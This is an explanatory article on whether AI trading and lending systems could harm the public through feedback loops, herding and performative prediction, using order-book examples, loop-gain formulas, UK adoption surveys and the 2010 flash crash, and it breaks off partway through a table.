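# Could AI trading systems manipulate the public through feedback loops?

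## How markets set prices and how much AI decides

Computer programs have placed orders on stock, bond and currency exchanges for decades. In the 2020s, banks, fund managers and private investors began adding artificial intelligence to their trading systems. Some of the new programs learn a trading strategy by trial and error. Others use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read the news, choose an investment and place the trade. Savers also ask chatbots questions about money.

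Some officials and economists fear that such systems could push prices, credit and public mood through chain reactions that nobody intended. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave an official version of this fear in Milan in November 2026. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, Barr warned that reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading, and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilize markets. The fear as a whole rests on six premises:

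1. AI systems decide enough trades, loans and advice to move markets.
2. Their actions feed back on themselves, so that one price move causes the next.
3. The outcome can amount to manipulation, even if no person planned it.
4. The public bears the harm, and not only professional traders.
5. Nobody can predict the outcome in advance.
6. Nobody can audit it afterwards, that is, reconstruct from records what happened and why.

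Each premise can be false while the others are true. A chain reaction might ruin savers without meeting any legal definition of manipulation, and investigators can sometimes reconstruct a crash that nobody foresaw. Judging the first premise requires some knowledge of how markets set prices.

### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the book for one company's shares holds six orders:

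| Side | Shares | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell | 300 | $100.20 |
| Sell | 200 | $100.10 |
| Buy | 100 | $100.00 |
| Buy | 200 | $99.90 |
| Buy | 300 | $99.50 |
| Buy | 400 | $99.00 |

No trade happens yet, because the highest buyer offers ten cents less than the lowest seller wants. Then a fund decides to sell 500 shares at once, at whatever price it can get. The exchange matches the sale with the highest buy order first and works down. The fund sells 100 shares at $100.00, 200 at $99.90 and the last 200 at $99.50, for an average of $99.76 a share. The highest remaining buy order is at $99.50, 50 cents lower than before the sale, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

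That half dollar is the price impact of the sale, the change in price that a trade itself causes. A sale of 50 shares would have had no price impact, because the order at $100.00 could have absorbed it. The sale of 500 shares would also have had none if every buying order had been ten times as large. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much.

Much of the liquidity in a market comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. They don't have to believe in the company, and they can usually cancel their orders within a fraction of a second. If the orders at $99.90 and $99.50 belong to market makers who get nervous and cancel, the same sale of 500 shares pushes the price down to $99.00, which doubles the fall and leaves no buy orders in the book.

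So any trader, human or machine, can move a price with a large enough order, and a smaller order is enough when liquidity falls. The first premise has to mean more than this, namely that AI systems decide so many trades, or such similar ones, that the price movement spreads well beyond one share and lasts well beyond one afternoon.

### Three kinds of trading program

Automated trading programs differ in whether a person or the software works out the strategy. Much of the alarm about AI in markets comes from counting every automated order as AI.

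Fixed-rule algorithms are the oldest kind and probably still the most familiar. A programmer writes down what to do, such as selling a large holding in small slices over the day or cutting a position when the price falls by 5%, and the computer does it very fast. Such rules can do great damage, and one of them was selling heavily during the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. But anyone with the code can read the strategy in it. The business professor Dans (2026), in *El trader, el mono y la inteligencia artificial*, points out that much institutional trading was automatic long before people began to call all of it artificial intelligence. Dans sees the novelty in small investors' access to packaged tools that only rich institutions could once afford.

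In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer gives the program a numerical goal, such as trading profit, and the program learns how to reach it by trial and error. In slides that the European Central Bank published in 2026, the economist Itay Goldstein reserves the term "AI-powered trading" for systems that combine algorithmic trading with reinforcement learning. Goldstein's example is Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table. Each row is a situation (the price has just risen), and each column is an action (buy, sell, wait). Each cell holds a number, Q, which is the program's estimate of the profit from taking that action in that situation and acting well afterwards.

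After every step the program corrects one cell by blending the old number with what has just happened:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, the weight on new experience, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on later profit. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the cell for "price has risen, buy" holds 10. The program buys and earns 4, and the highest cell for the situation that follows holds 20. The new experience is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, and the cell moves to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 22 = 11.2, so the program now rates buying after a rise slightly higher. It usually picks the action with the highest number (exploitation) and occasionally tries another to see what happens (exploration). After many thousands of such steps, the table amounts to a strategy that no person wrote.

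The program's reward depends only on profit. If its own buying raised the price and produced the profit of 4, the update is the same as if it had correctly forecast the rise.

It is hard to establish how many real trading desks run programs like these. Goldstein says that limited data make the programs difficult to study in actual markets, so researchers have them trade against each other in simulated ones.

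The newest trading systems are LLM agents, programs built on a large language model that read information, decide and act with little human input. Their behaviour comes from general training on text and a written instruction, not from a table of past profits. Public contests give a first impression of how they trade. In May 2026, Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* described Alpha Arena, in which the startup Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each per contest and let them trade US technology stocks for two weeks. Over four contests the group lost about a third of its money, and only six of the 32 results showed a profit. The differences in how the models traded are more striking than the losses. Under the same prompt, xAI's Grok placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418, which suggests that the instruction an owner gives such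 an agent is a poor guide to what it will do.

These contests are small and informal, and developers have released stronger models since, so they are weak evidence of what an LLM agent could earn with good data and careful engineering. They better reflect how firms saw LLM trading in early 2026. The same report found that banks and hedge funds used language models to parse news, draft memos and detect fraud, but insisted on a "human in the loop" wherever real money was at stake.

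### What it would mean for AI to control a market

"AI controls the markets" can refer to the share of orders that machines place, the ownership of equipment that everyone uses, or the authority to decide what to buy and sell. The figures for these three differ widely, and people often cite one as proof of another.

The large percentages measure the share of trading that passes through an algorithm of any kind. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, a promotional article that draws on exchange data, reports that algorithms accounted for 17% of turnover in the cash market of India's National Stock Exchange in the financial year 2011 and 50% in 2025, with a share closer to 70% in equity derivatives. When a pension fund's manager decides to sell and a fixed-rule program splits the sale into smaller orders, the whole amount counts as algorithmic, though no AI took part in the decision.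 These estimates, like the older ones for other countries, therefore measure automation rather than AI. Nobody has published a comparable count for AI. The closest is a remark that the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky made at a conference in May 2026, reported in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He said AI still had a relatively small presence among trading algorithms, but gave no percentage.

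Ownership of shared infrastructure is much more concentrated. Trading firms rent computing power, buy market data, and increasingly license AI models. Many also measure their risks on another company's platform, such as BlackRock's Aladdin. In the UK, the three largest cloud and computing providers made up 79% of the provider relationships that financial firms reported in 2026, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models made up 54%, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a provider.

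A cloud company does not pick its customers' trades, so this is control only in a loose sense. The danger is that one fault could affect many customers at once. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the example of a supplier's faulty software update that makes several institutions miscalculate their risks together, after which they might all sell for the same wrong reason. Only 24% of the surveyed firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they depended on, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, wrote in the bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that advances in AI were deepening the links across the system through common technologies and providers.

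### Who decides in 2026

The first premise requires AI to have the authority to decide, and most of the evidence suggests that it has little. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes the committee's review of how financial firms were using advanced AI, which it took to include complex deep learning and generative and agentic systems. The committee found little evidence that firms used such systems for core trading and investment, or to decide on credit and insurance, and concluded that firms had not adopted them in a way that would present systemic risk.

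The committee's explanation was that firms judged advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict, so the risks of using it for important decisions outweighed the gains. So far, the unpredictability in the fifth premise has made the first less true. But the committee expected firms' assessments to change as the technology improves, and said adoption could at some point accelerate significantly. It added that firms may not take into account harm to others, such as a market more prone to sharp moves. In *Agents of change*, in June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden, went further and thought the financial system was likely to evolve quickly into one where AI agents devise and execute trading strategies.

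The most detailed figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published on 26 October. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The 86% figure has little to do with trading. Lewis Silkin reports that operations and IT made up the largest group of uses, about 31%.

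Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the findings on agents come from a smaller group of 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

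The respondents and questions changed after 2024, so the rise from 75% to 86% is only a rough guide, and the answers describe only the firms that took part. The percentages also count all firms equally, whatever their size. The ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, so a policy change at one of them could have more effect than changes at dozens of small firms.

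Surveys elsewhere give numbers that look incompatible at first:

- In Hong Kong the securities regulator questioned 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, for work that included some trading-related tasks.
- Retail Banker International reports from a global study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that 52% of firms were experimenting with agentic AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* stresses the wide gap between such experiments and use across a whole firm.
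- The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reports.

The last result would mean that more than half of all financial firms have autonomous agents, compared with 2% in the British survey. Different samples may explain part of the gap, but different definitions of "autonomy" probably explain more. The British figure is at least 46% if autonomy means permission to act within set limits, and 2% if the agent must be free to choose its own course across a broad range of tasks. The looser definition includes agents that have no effect on prices, such as one that can reset a customer's password without approval.

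The reports agree more about trading itself. 凤凰网, summarising a *Financial Times* article of 13 November, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. A week later, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but the survey figures also support their view. In late November, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter.

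This picture may understate how much AI shapes the decisions people make, both at funds and among private investors. Republic World describes AlphaGPT, a system at the fund manager Man Group in which one AI agent proposes trading ideas, another writes the code and a third tests the results. A person still chooses which ideas get money, but from a list that AI drew up. Among people aged 18 to 40 with little investing experience, 80% have turned to AI for help with investing, according to FCA figures in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Their chatbot has no authority over their money but may still have a good deal of influence on where it goes.

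The other is the set of markets that a survey of regulated British firms does not cover. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed conference that adaptive, AI-driven programs were already active on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges for bets on future events, where profitable opportunities vanished almost as soon as they appeared. Kedrosky also described a simulation in which traders began to move in step and one crisis followed another once AI traders made up about 6% of the market, or even less. The result is early, Kedrosky called the model experimental, and real markets may well have a higher threshold or none. Still, the simulation shows why a small AI share of trading cannot settle the first premise alone. The share needed depends on how strongly other traders respond to the AI's first move.

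## How a feedback loop moves prices and credit

When prices fall, some investors have to sell and others choose to. If their selling pushes prices down again, the market has a feedback loop, in which a price move causes actions that push the price further in the same direction. The damage depends mostly on the loop gain r, the size of the follow-on move caused by each unit of the first move.

Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 1%, and r is 0.5. The fall causes enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%, which causes a further fall of 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on. For a first move of size m, the total is

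total = m + rm + r²m + r³m + …

Multiplying everything by r gives the same series without its first term, so r × total = total − m. Solving for the total gives

total = m / (1 − r)

The formula holds only while r is below 1. At 1 or more the rounds never shrink, and the sum has no limit. For a first fall of 1%, adding up the percentages and ignoring compounding, the totals are:

| Loop gain r | Total fall |
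| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 26% after ten rounds, and still accelerating |

When r is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the total. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total, although it adds only 0.05 percentage points to the second round.

The gain can also be negative. If a fall attracts more bargain hunters than sellers, the price then rises. With r at −0.5, for example, a first fall of 1% ends as a fall of about 0.67%. Real markets contain both kinds of investor, so r measures their net effect, and it changes with who is trading and how much liquidity there is.

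### Forced selling

Borrowing creates the simplest loop, because it can force investors to sell regardless of what they think of the price. A fund's leverage is the value of its assets divided by its own money. For example, a fund that holds 100 of assets, bought with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money, has a leverage of ten. If its leverage may not exceed ten, the fund is already at its limit.

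A 1% fall in the price leaves it with 99 of assets. It still owes 90, so its own money is down to 9, and its leverage is 11. With 9 of its own money it may hold only 90 of assets, so it must sell 9 and repay lenders with the proceeds. Suppose that sale lowers the price by a further 0.5%. The remaining 90 of assets are now worth 89.55, the fund's own money is 8.55, and it may hold only 85.5. It has to sell again. If price impact is proportional to the amount sold, the first four rounds go like this:

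| Round | Price fall | Assets after the fall | Own money | Must sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 99.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 89.55 | 8.55 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 0.225% | 85.31 | 8.36 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.096% | 83.50 | 8.28 | 0.72 |

The selling fades out after the price has fallen by about 1.9%. By then the fund has sold about 16 of assets and lost 18% of its own money, compared with 10% from the original fall alone. The formula predicts a total fall of 2% for r = 0.5. The actual fall is a little smaller because the fund shrinks as it sells, which slightly lowers the gain with each round.

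In this example the gain is

r = (leverage limit − 1) × assets held × price impact per unit sold

With a limit of five and 20 of its own money, the same fund would have a starting gain of 0.22 instead of 0.5. If the limit stayed at ten but the market were half as liquid, the gain would start at 1, and the price would fall by about 5% before the fund had shrunk enough for the selling to stop. The assets in the formula can also belong to several funds, since ten small funds with the same holdings and the same limit produce the same loop as one large fund.

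The loop can also push prices up. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) describes how rising prices make investments look less risky, which loosens the limits on borrowing and lets investors buy more. Limits that protect each lender can therefore add to booms and busts across the whole market.

In the table, the fund is back at its limit after every sale, but a large fund may not be able to get back to its limit by selling. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) models a fund that sells a big position gradually and values what it has left at the latest price. The fund's leverage always rises at first, because the loss on the unsold shares raises leverage by more than the sale reduces it. If the starting leverage multiplied by the price impact of selling the whole position exceeds 1.5, leverage grows without limit, and the fund's own money runs out before it has finished selling.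 For a fund at nine times leverage, this happens if selling the whole position would move the price by more than a sixth.

Buyers who have an independent view of what an asset is worth can stop the feedback loop. In the simulated markets of *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026), leveraged investors had to sell when they could not meet margin calls (lenders' demands for more money). A direct shock set off a spiral of forced sales, but stress from a neighbouring market did not. The spiral added practically nothing in that case because the model pulled prices back towards fundamental value and forced sellers could get out with small losses. The model assumes this pull, so the result depends on patient buyers, who may be missing in the worst crashes.

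### Measuring the gain in real markets

Researchers can rarely measure r directly, because they don't know which sales were forced. They can on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes every open position and every forced sale. In October 2025, Hyperliquid went through a cascade of liquidations, in which an exchange automatically closes the positions of traders whose own money is running out. The cascade was part of the largest single-day liquidation event on record in perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on a coin's price with borrowed money. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) counted how many further liquidations each forced sale triggered on average and found that the number "never came near the critical boundary" of 1, so even a cascade this large did not need a runaway loop. But the count leaves out people who sold from fear and market makers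 who cancelled their orders, so the gain of the market as a whole may have been higher.

For ordinary markets, statisticians estimate a quantity related to r from the timing of price changes. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Its branching ratio, n, is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains that each event from outside sets off, on average, n / (1 − n) others, directly or indirectly. Adding the original event gives 1 / (1 − n), which has the same form as the loop formula but counts price changes without measuring their size.

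*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) fitted this model to US market data from 1998 to 2010, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, and found that the branching ratio had risen over the period. Growth in trading activity did not explain the rise. Later estimates for several markets were close to 1, which would mean that those markets are always on the verge of runaway feedback.

That picture is doubtful because the usual method assumes that n is constant and below 1, so it cannot detect higher values. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) examined systems that are mostly calm but have short bursts with n above 1. In one case with a burst at 1.35, triggered events made up a median 92% of all events, which an analyst would normally read as a steady ratio of 0.92. A market that seems always close to instability may therefore be stable most of the time and unstable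 only briefly.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known fast feedback loop in the stock market happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, with no news to explain either move.

The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, in 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main steps. Prices had already been swinging all day and liquidity was thin. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The E-mini is a futures contract on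 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

A fixed-rule program handled the selling. It targeted a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. If 100,000 contracts had changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next, even if the price had collapsed.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. Other firms bought E-minis and simultaneously sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the high-frequency traders and other market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. They had to sell the contracts on, and for a while they sold them to one another. Euromoney's *Securities trading*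 reports that this is called the "hot potato" effect.

Each time two fast traders passed a contract back and forth, trading volume rose, although no lasting buyer had appeared. The program then sold faster, because its rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts.

Meanwhile, buy orders in the order book had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts by 2:45:28, under 1% of the book's depth that morning. According to a letter from the exchange's owner, CME Group, which the SEC published, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second in the last moments, as several sellers sold 1,100 contracts. The last 6 of those points took five thousandths of a second, on about 400 contracts from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Those automatic sales, worth about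 $20 million, moved the main US stock index future by more than half a percent through a feedback loop alone.

At that point a safety mechanism at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still place and cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb, although the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

Many individual shares had their largest falls later, when private investors' stop orders reached markets with almost no buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but if an investor's stop order had sold at half the earlier price, the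 sale stood because the price had moved by less than 60%.

No learning AI was involved. The mutual fund's program followed one instruction about volume, and a stop order is even simpler. So the second premise, that automated actions can feed back on themselves, was true of markets before AI began trading in them. AI could strengthen or weaken that feedback.

### What researchers still dispute about the crash

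Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, even while the price was falling, but that traditional market makers changed their behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by taking the available orders ahead of slower traders.

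The size of the fall is harder to explain. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) estimated that a sale of this size should lower prices by 0.61%, using a method calibrated on about 400,000 trades in US shares. Prices actually fell by 5.12%. If feedback accounted for the whole gap, the loop formula would give an r of 1 − 0.61/5.12, or about 0.88. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest instead that the speed of the selling made its temporary impact larger. The two explanations overlap, because a faster sale leaves less time for new buyers to arrive.

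Others doubt that the mutual fund started it. Eric Hunsader of the data firm Nanex told Euromoney that the fund's program was a red herring, and Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately. That argument looks weak because Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the fund's trading records, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at whatever price is available.

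Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers a different explanation, but only "suggestive evidence" for it. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares behind it, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares until the gap closes. Shortly before the crash this link broke down, so the mutual fund was selling only to the buyers in one market. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the true cause was still not understood.

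Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the full order book millisecond by millisecond. They judged the official account consistent with the data, and thought it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities had accused of placing deceptive orders, had caused the crash. They also found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed started to mark these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted their data, and returned once they could see which prices were old. If so, the five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. Aldrich and colleagues called this part of their work preliminary.

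The dispute is mostly about what started and ended the fall. Much less disputed is the stage in between, when buy orders disappeared and automatic sales continued into a nearly empty order book.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Credit can also have a feedback loop, which takes years instead of seconds. The signal that feeds back is a forecast, such as a bank's estimate of how likely a customer is to default (fail to repay a loan). In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. Their first example is a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

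The worry that people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome it predicts is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that such reactions made economic forecasts invalid. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani later argued that a forecaster could, in principle, find a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it.

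A hypothetical example shows why a correct forecast may not be reassuring. In one region, 1,000 small shops each have a one-year loan from the same bank. Most repay the old loan each year by taking out a new one. If the bank renewed every loan, 40 shops (4%) would default.

The bank now starts using a model to predict the region's default rate. For each percentage point the model predicts, the bank refuses to renew 20 shops' loans. Fifteen of those shops find another lender. The other five would have survived with a new loan, but without one they default on the old loan. Each predicted percentage point therefore adds half a percentage point to the actual default rate.

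Suppose the first model is badly wrong and predicts a 12% default rate. The bank refuses 240 shops, and 60 of them default because they can't get a new loan. Another 40 shops would have failed anyway, so there are 100 defaults, or 10%. The bank's analysts compare this with the old rate of 4% and conclude that the model correctly predicted a rise in defaults. They retrain it on the new data, and it predicts 10%. The default rate falls to 9% the next year, then to 8.5%, and eventually settles at 8%.

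If the first model had correctly learned the old rate of 4%, the figures would have risen instead, to 6%, 7% and 7.5%, and settled at the same 8%. This follows from the loop formula with a first move of 4% and a gain of 0.5, since 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8. At that point the model predicts that 8% of the shops will default, and 8% do. Checking the forecasts against the outcomes would show no error, even though half of the defaults happened because the bank acted on the forecast.

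Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable: it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so further retraining leaves it unchanged. They proved when repeated retraining is sure to reach such a point. The proof uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one set of outcomes into the other.
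- β limits how abruptly the slope of the model's error can change when the data or the model changes a little.
- γ is a minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point.

Retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, because each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor, which corresponds to r, is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero. In the shops example, with squared error as the measure, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

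Above the threshold there is no such guarantee. If ten of every 20 refused shops, instead of five, failed for lack of a new loan, ε would be 1, and the predicted default rate would climb by four percentage points a year until the bank had stopped lending to the whole region. A model's forecasts can also swing back and forth for ever. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is always 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so each retraining switches the forecast to the opposite value.

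They also showed that, under similar conditions, a stable model is close to the most accurate one available once you account for how a model's use changes the outcomes it predicts. This result covers only forecasting error, so it doesn't measure the harm to the 40 extra shops that closed.

### How strong the evidence from lending is

Refusing credit can raise or lower the chance of default, depending on the borrower. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) includes a lending model in which a loan can make default less likely, by giving someone cash to get through a bad month, or more likely, by adding to a debt that is already too large. In the second case, a cautious model protects people by refusing the loan. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of loop self-negating and gives an example from a hospital. A forecast that a patient will have to return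 leads to extra care, so the patient does not return.

A feedback loop can also cause harm by changing who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes an experiment, using invented data, in which a lender raises interest rates because its model predicts more defaults. The safest customers leave because they are the most sensitive to price, so the remaining group is riskier, even if no individual borrower has become worse at repaying.

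*FairSense* (2025) describes how a loop could widen the credit gap between two groups, even when a lender starts with rules that look fair, such as approving the same share of each group. If members of one group default somewhat more often, their credit scores fall faster and fewer of them qualify next time. This too is an illustration. The credit simulation in Perdomo and colleagues' paper starts from a real dataset, but it isn't evidence of a self-fulfilling loop either, because it assumes that whether applicants default is fixed, even as they change their details to get a better score.

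Evidence from actual lenders is much thinner than the theory. The closest comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company. Loans on which the company aimed for a higher return defaulted more often. A self-fulfilling loop would produce that pattern, because expensive loans are harder to repay, but so would a lender that correctly identifies risky customers and charges them more. The audit also found that, at the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. These differences indicate how well the company's prices matched risk, but not whether the prices changed anybody's behaviour.

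Another gap in the data is that the audit's default rates cover only people who received a loan. Measuring the loop also requires knowing how rejected applicants would have done with one, and nobody knows that. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) makes a related point about changing models. A more lenient model might offer cheap loans to people who used to look risky and who would then repay them, but records from the years of the stricter model would not show this.

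*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests that banks could predict default separately for each interest rate they might charge. For the 1,000 shops, the bank would make one forecast with renewal and one without, and the difference would reveal the 40 avoidable failures. To learn both numbers, the bank would have to renew some loans that its model rejects, ideally at random. It could then estimate its own loop gain. Without such trials, the credit loop is plausible, but its size is unknown. Measuring the loop also gets harder once customers learn what the model rewards and change their habits accordingly.

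### Amplification without a manipulator

A feedback loop can form even if no one gains from it. The leveraged fund in the example loses more of its own money because it sells, and the bank ends up with twice as many defaults. INSEAD Knowledge reports an estimate that the seller many people blame for the flash crash lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at poor prices while the markets were disconnected.

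Manipulation means giving others a false picture of supply, demand or price, or setting an artificial price, and a manipulator may use a feedback loop to do either. A trader who suspects that many stop orders sit just below the current price could sell enough to trigger them, then buy back at a lower price from the people who placed them. The loop gain determines how far the price moves for each dollar the trader spends. But the price chart can look identical when the first sale comes from a pension fund that needs cash, so a violent price move alone doesn't prove manipulation.

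## What happens when many AI investors act alike

Loop gain depends partly on how many investors sell at once. A single fund can usually find buyers when it sells, but if thousands of accounts sell in the same minute, many of the likely buyers are selling too. Economists call it herding when many investors make the same trade at the same time, even if they don't copy or know about one another.

### Why investors make the same trade

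Herding has at least four causes, and AI could strengthen each of them.

AI investors may rely on the same data. Programs that read the same news feed can react to the same headline within seconds, even if it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a typing error that sent shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft up 67% in after-hours trading.

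AI investors may also share models. Two advisers with different clients can reach the same conclusion if both ask the same language model what a headline means. Michael Barr warned in Milan that traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data could trade like a herd, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

Investors who disagree can still herd if they share the same risk limits. Two funds may hold opposite views of a company but sell its shares on the same day because both have a rule to sell when volatility (the size of typical price swings) passes a set level. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) notes that before the crash of October 1987, investors had put $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that sold as prices fell.

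The last cause is copying, which can be sensible for the person who does it. A fund manager who loses money is less likely to be fired if everybody else has lost as much.

A remedy for one cause of similar trading may do nothing about another. For example, if regulators made every bank use a different AI model, the banks could still all sell when volatility reached the same limit.

Whatever its cause, herding removes the protection that large numbers usually give. Suppose each trader's orders contain an error, a part that does nothing to push the price towards the asset's true value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gives the variance of the average error among N traders as

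(1 − ρ̄)σ²/N + ρ̄σ²

where σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of any two traders. The left-hand term shrinks as more traders join, but the right-hand term stays the same.

If 10,000 traders each typically err by $100 and their errors are independent, their average error is typically about $1. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.25, the average error is typically about $50, and it would still be about $50 with a million traders. Because this danger comes from correlation between traders, checking programs one at a time can miss it. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows that trading programs can each pass an audit and still be fragile as a group if they all respond to the same factors, such as interest rates.

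### Whether risk grows faster than adoption

Meng and Chen combine herding with feedback in a single formula for the loop gain:

r = φρβ/λ′

- φ is the share of institutional investors that trade on AI signals.
- ρ measures how alike those signals are, from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (the same error everywhere).
- β is the strength of the feedback from an asset's price to its true value. A low share price can make a company's borrowing dearer and so damage the company. If β is 0.28 and the price is $10 below the true value, the true value falls by $2.80 in the next period.
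- λ′ is the effective price impact per unit of net buying or selling.

As in the earlier loops, the total move is 1 / (1 − r) times the original move. If AI signals are independent or prices don't affect true values, r is zero and the model has no amplification.

Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, which makes the top of the fraction 0.118. The bottom depends on the variances of the asset's true value, the error that AI systems share, and trades by people with no information. If all three variances are equal and there are many investors, the model's price impact is 0.5 / √(1 + φ²ρ²), or 0.46. The loop gain is then 0.118 / 0.46, or about 0.26, and an initial fall of 10% grows to 13.4%. This 34% increase is well inside Meng and Chen's range, in which AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

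Their main claim is that this extra loss grows faster than adoption. Keeping ρ and β fixed and changing only the share of AI investors gives:

| AI share | r if price impact stays at 0.5 | r in the model | Final fall after an initial 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 10.3% |
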